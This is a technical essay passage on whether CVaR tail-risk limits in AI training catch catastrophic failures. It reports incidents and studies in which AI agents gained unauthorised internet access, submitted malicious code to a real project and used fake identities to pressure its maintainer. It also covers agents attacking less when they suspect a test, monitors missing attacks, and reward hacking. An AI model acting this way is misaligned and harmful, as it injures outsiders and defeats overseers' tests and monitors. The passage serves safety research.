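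The check also doesn't limit the CVaR of the whole task, because it covers only the next step. Suppose the budget is 10 and each step costs 50 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The CVaR of one step at α = 0.95 is 10, so the step passes. If it costs nothing, the budget is still 10 and the next step passes too. Over ten steps, the probability of incurring the cost of 50 is 9.6%. The worst 5% of tasks therefore all cost 50, five times the budget.

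## Whether tail-risk constraints address catastrophic failures of learned AI systems

Researchers often justify tail objectives by citing the risk of disasters. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* says that optimising CVaR "ensures the prevention of catastrophic outcomes of a policy". *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* argues that controlling the whole cost distribution also addresses possible failures outside the training distribution, which constraints on the mean cost may miss.

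A sound inequality supports this view. Suppose that costs are never negative and that a catastrophe costs M, far more than the limit β. If its probability is p, it contributes pM/ε to CVaR, so any policy that meets the limit has

$$p\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{M}.$$

With ε = 0.05, β = 50 and M = 1,000,000, a catastrophe can occur in at most 2.5 episodes per million. A limit of 50 on the mean would allow 50 per million.

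However, the inequality applies to the true CVaR of the deployed system. A training algorithm only has an estimate from a limited number of episodes, run under training conditions and scored with a cost function that may be wrong.

### Events too rare to sample

In 100,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that an event with a probability of one in a million never happens. If the event costs a million, it adds 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶/0.05 = 20 to the true CVaR at ε = 0.05. The estimate from a batch of 100,000 episodes is never close to that:

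| Events in the batch | Probability | Addition to the estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | about 200 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | about 400 or more |

Suppose the limit on CVaR is 50 and ordinary costs alone give a CVaR of 40, but a rare catastrophic event raises the true value to about 60, so the policy breaks the limit. Nine batches out of ten don't contain the event, so they give an estimate near 40 and lower the multiplier λ. The estimates average to roughly the true value only over hundreds of batches. An agent that trains for tens of millions of episodes may therefore learn to avoid the event, but one that trains for only 100,000 will probably never encounter it.

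Zhao and colleagues note that training can still lower the probability of an output that never appears in a sample, either because other outputs gain probability or because the model generalises from similar ones. A limit on collision damage could therefore prevent fatal crashes if minor crashes have the same causes. It is much less likely to help when the disaster has no milder version.

Testing a trained system has the same problem, since an auditor needs about three million episodes in which the event does not occur to be 95% confident that the event's probability is at most one in a million.

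### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such events before they happen. Many prompts that seem harmless in a test have a small probability of producing a harmful response, which they call the elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest. The method has four steps:

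1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes to find a score that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which EVO also used to fit the tail of a cost distribution. The line implies that the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and repeating the step gives 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

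Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, rather than of harmful answers in general.

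Even an accurate forecast of this kind can be too coarse to determine whether a CVaR limit is met. If an event has a cost of a million and a forecast probability of one in a million, a tenfold error in either direction means its contribution to CVaR could be anywhere from 2 to 200, so a limit of 50 could be easily met or far exceeded.

The next step was to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with a practical amount of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a quick test can miss. They put 313 harmful questions to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

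To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered each model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change with importance weights, as CeSoR does. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also used risk estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the random split put rewordings of the same question in both. The method used by Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single answers from models that do not reason before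 answering.

### When deployment differs from training

Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. A CVaR limit allows for some change in the distribution, because its risk envelope includes every distribution that multiplies training probabilities by at most 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, an event with a training probability of 0.001 is given a probability of at most 0.02, so if it costs 10,000, it adds at most 200 to CVaR. But if its probability in deployment is 0.1, it adds 1,000 to the mean cost alone. An event with a training probability of zero adds nothing to CVaR, however high its cost.

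A designer can get more protection against changed conditions by training with a smaller tail fraction. If no outcome is more than k times as likely in deployment as in training, the deployed CVaR at tail fraction ε is at most the training CVaR at ε/k. This is because the change in conditions multiplies each probability by at most k, and CVaR's reweighting multiplies it by at most another 1/ε. To cover a hundredfold increase in probability at ε = 0.05, the agent must train at ε = 0.0005, where 100,000 episodes contain only 50 tail episodes.

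Real changes can be far larger. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to choose each of the 26 wordings, the average probability would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the original.

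Even a very large sample of episodes is of little use for estimating tail risk if few of them come from the conditions that produce failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one per 120 million. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts with possible internet access had found three of the four, or one per 47,000. Neither rate predicts how often such access would occur in a deployment with a different mix of tasks.

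### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had an incident during a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

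Such behaviour occurred in nine of the 43 runs (21%), so a CVaR estimate from these runs at ε = 0.05 would be based entirely on runs with that behaviour. But the conditions were unusual, because AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI could not determine how likely the behaviour was under other conditions.

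Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated | Main stated reason for not attacking |
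|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
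| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical obstacles |

These rates could overestimate or underestimate attacks in deployment. A model that believes the environment is fake may attack when it otherwise would not, which could inflate the rate for GPT-6 Astra. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 expressed that suspicion in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks reflects better alignment. The 0% rate for GPT-5.5 is weak reassurance because its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and it might attack where there are none.

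A tail limit can fail completely if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent attacks in 10% of ordinary episodes but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Its attack rate in tests is then 0.5%. If it recognises every test, the test data contain no attacks, so attacks do not affect the CVaR estimated from those data. Training under a tail limit could produce such an agent, because a policy that never attacks and one that attacks only outside training have the same CVaR in training.

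Asking a model whether an action is harmful does not reliably show whether it will take that action. In replays of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more clarifications, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack. A cost estimate based on the model's answers would have missed these attacks.

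Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning states that the environment is simulated. They note that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, so a model can also mistake real work for a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice when estimating CVaR would keep those test episodes in the tail.

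### Costs that miss the harm

An episode enters the tail only if the cost function assigns it a high cost. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If that monitor had supplied the cost, the incident would have received a low cost, and changing the size of the tail would not have corrected this.

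Errors in a learned reward can also undermine training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true value plus an error. RLHF usually discourages drift from the original model by penalizing the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The paper proves that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with a divergence close to zero and no more true value than the original model.

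This happens because a heavy tail makes extreme errors common enough that a small KL divergence from the original model can greatly increase their probability. Suppose the error is Pareto with tail index 2, so that the original model produces responses with an error above one million with probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the mean reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If the error were exponential with mean 1, raising the probability of such responses to 10⁻⁵ would require a divergence of about 10.

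Kwa and colleagues do not study cost limits, but the example suggests that a CVaR limit might not stop this exploit. Even if the cost model gave each of these responses a cost of 10,000, they would add only 10⁻⁵ × 10,000/0.05 = 2 to CVaR.

Heavy-tailed errors in the cost model affect a CVaR limit differently from a mean limit. If the cost model mistakenly gives a harmful response a cost of −1,000,000, that response can offset thousands of costly ones in the mean. Under CVaR, it drops out of the tail, so its harm goes uncounted but it does not offset the costs of other responses. Overestimated costs are worse for CVaR, because a few harmless responses with enormous assigned costs can dominate the tail average, and training then concentrates on removing them.

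Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot responses with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found no sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the mean reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. They expect that future reward sources could still have heavy-tailed errors, and point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem. However, bounding the cost in the same way would weaken a tail limit. If the cost were capped at 1,000, the one-in-a-million event with a cost of a million would add 0.02 to CVaR instead of 20.

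### Catastrophes without a finite price

CVaR is finite only if the tail has a finite mean. If the cost C satisfies P(C > z) = 1/z for every z above 1, its mean is infinite, and so is its CVaR at every confidence level. The CVaR of any finite sample is still finite, so this is not obvious from a sample. At ε = 0.05, the typical estimate rises by about 46 each time the number of episodes grows tenfold, without ever converging.

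Assigning an infinite cost to a disaster such as human extinction gives every policy with any chance of extinction an infinite CVaR, so a limit on CVaR cannot distinguish a chance of one in ten from one in a trillion.

A finite cost, on the other hand, lets savings on ordinary costs make up for a risk of ruin. Suppose ruin costs a million and CVaR at ε = 0.05 may not exceed 200:

| Policy | CVaR from ordinary costs | Probability of ruin | Total CVaR | Meets the limit |
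|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but costly | 210 | 0 | 210 | no |
| Cheap but risky | 100 | 4 in a million | about 180 | yes |

The limit rules out the policy that never causes ruin but allows the one that has a 98% chance of causing ruin at least once over a million episodes.

CVaR describes the cost of a single episode, but the chance of ruin accumulates over episodes. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion episodes, the probability of ruin per episode must be at most about 10⁻¹¹. By the inequality at the start of this section, a CVaR limit of 50 guarantees this only if the designer sets the cost of ruin at 250 billion or more. A separate limit on the probability of ruin is simpler and prevents lower ordinary costs from offsetting a higher chance of ruin, though it is just as hard to check from samples.

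### Where tail limits still help

Limits that weight severity still work better than limits on average cost when the harm is common enough to appear in samples and the cost function can measure how severe it is. Damaged cargo and toxic chatbot replies are examples, and most of the language-model trials tested harms of this kind. These limits also give some protection against moderate changes in conditions.

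Stress sampling like CeSoR's extends this to rare events that the designer knows how to provoke. If a sampler raises the probability of the one-in-a-million event to one in a hundred, a batch of 100,000 episodes contains about 1,000 such events, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate of their contribution to CVaR then has a typical error of about 3%. Angell and colleagues achieved a 10- to 20-fold saving, which is much smaller than in this idealised case but still useful.

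Calculating the weights requires the event's probability under normal conditions, which is unknown for a new situation. For example, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues. If one deployed task in 100,000 resembled these scenarios and each attempt were assigned a cost of one million, the attempts would add 120 to CVaR at ε = 0.05. If only one task in ten million did, they would add 1.2. Stress sampling also cannot reveal harm that the cost function omits, and it may not expose an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

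For those failures, a tail limit needs to be combined with safeguards that do not depend on the same samples and cost function. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". During the July incident, AISI's security team noticed traffic through the anonymity network Tor, and the project's maintainer rejected the code. Neither safeguard depended on an estimate of how likely the attack was. But AISI reports that in several cases only human vigilance kept an attack from succeeding. Blocking internet access would have closed this route even if nobody had foreseen the attack. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is less independent, because the same false premise can mislead both.
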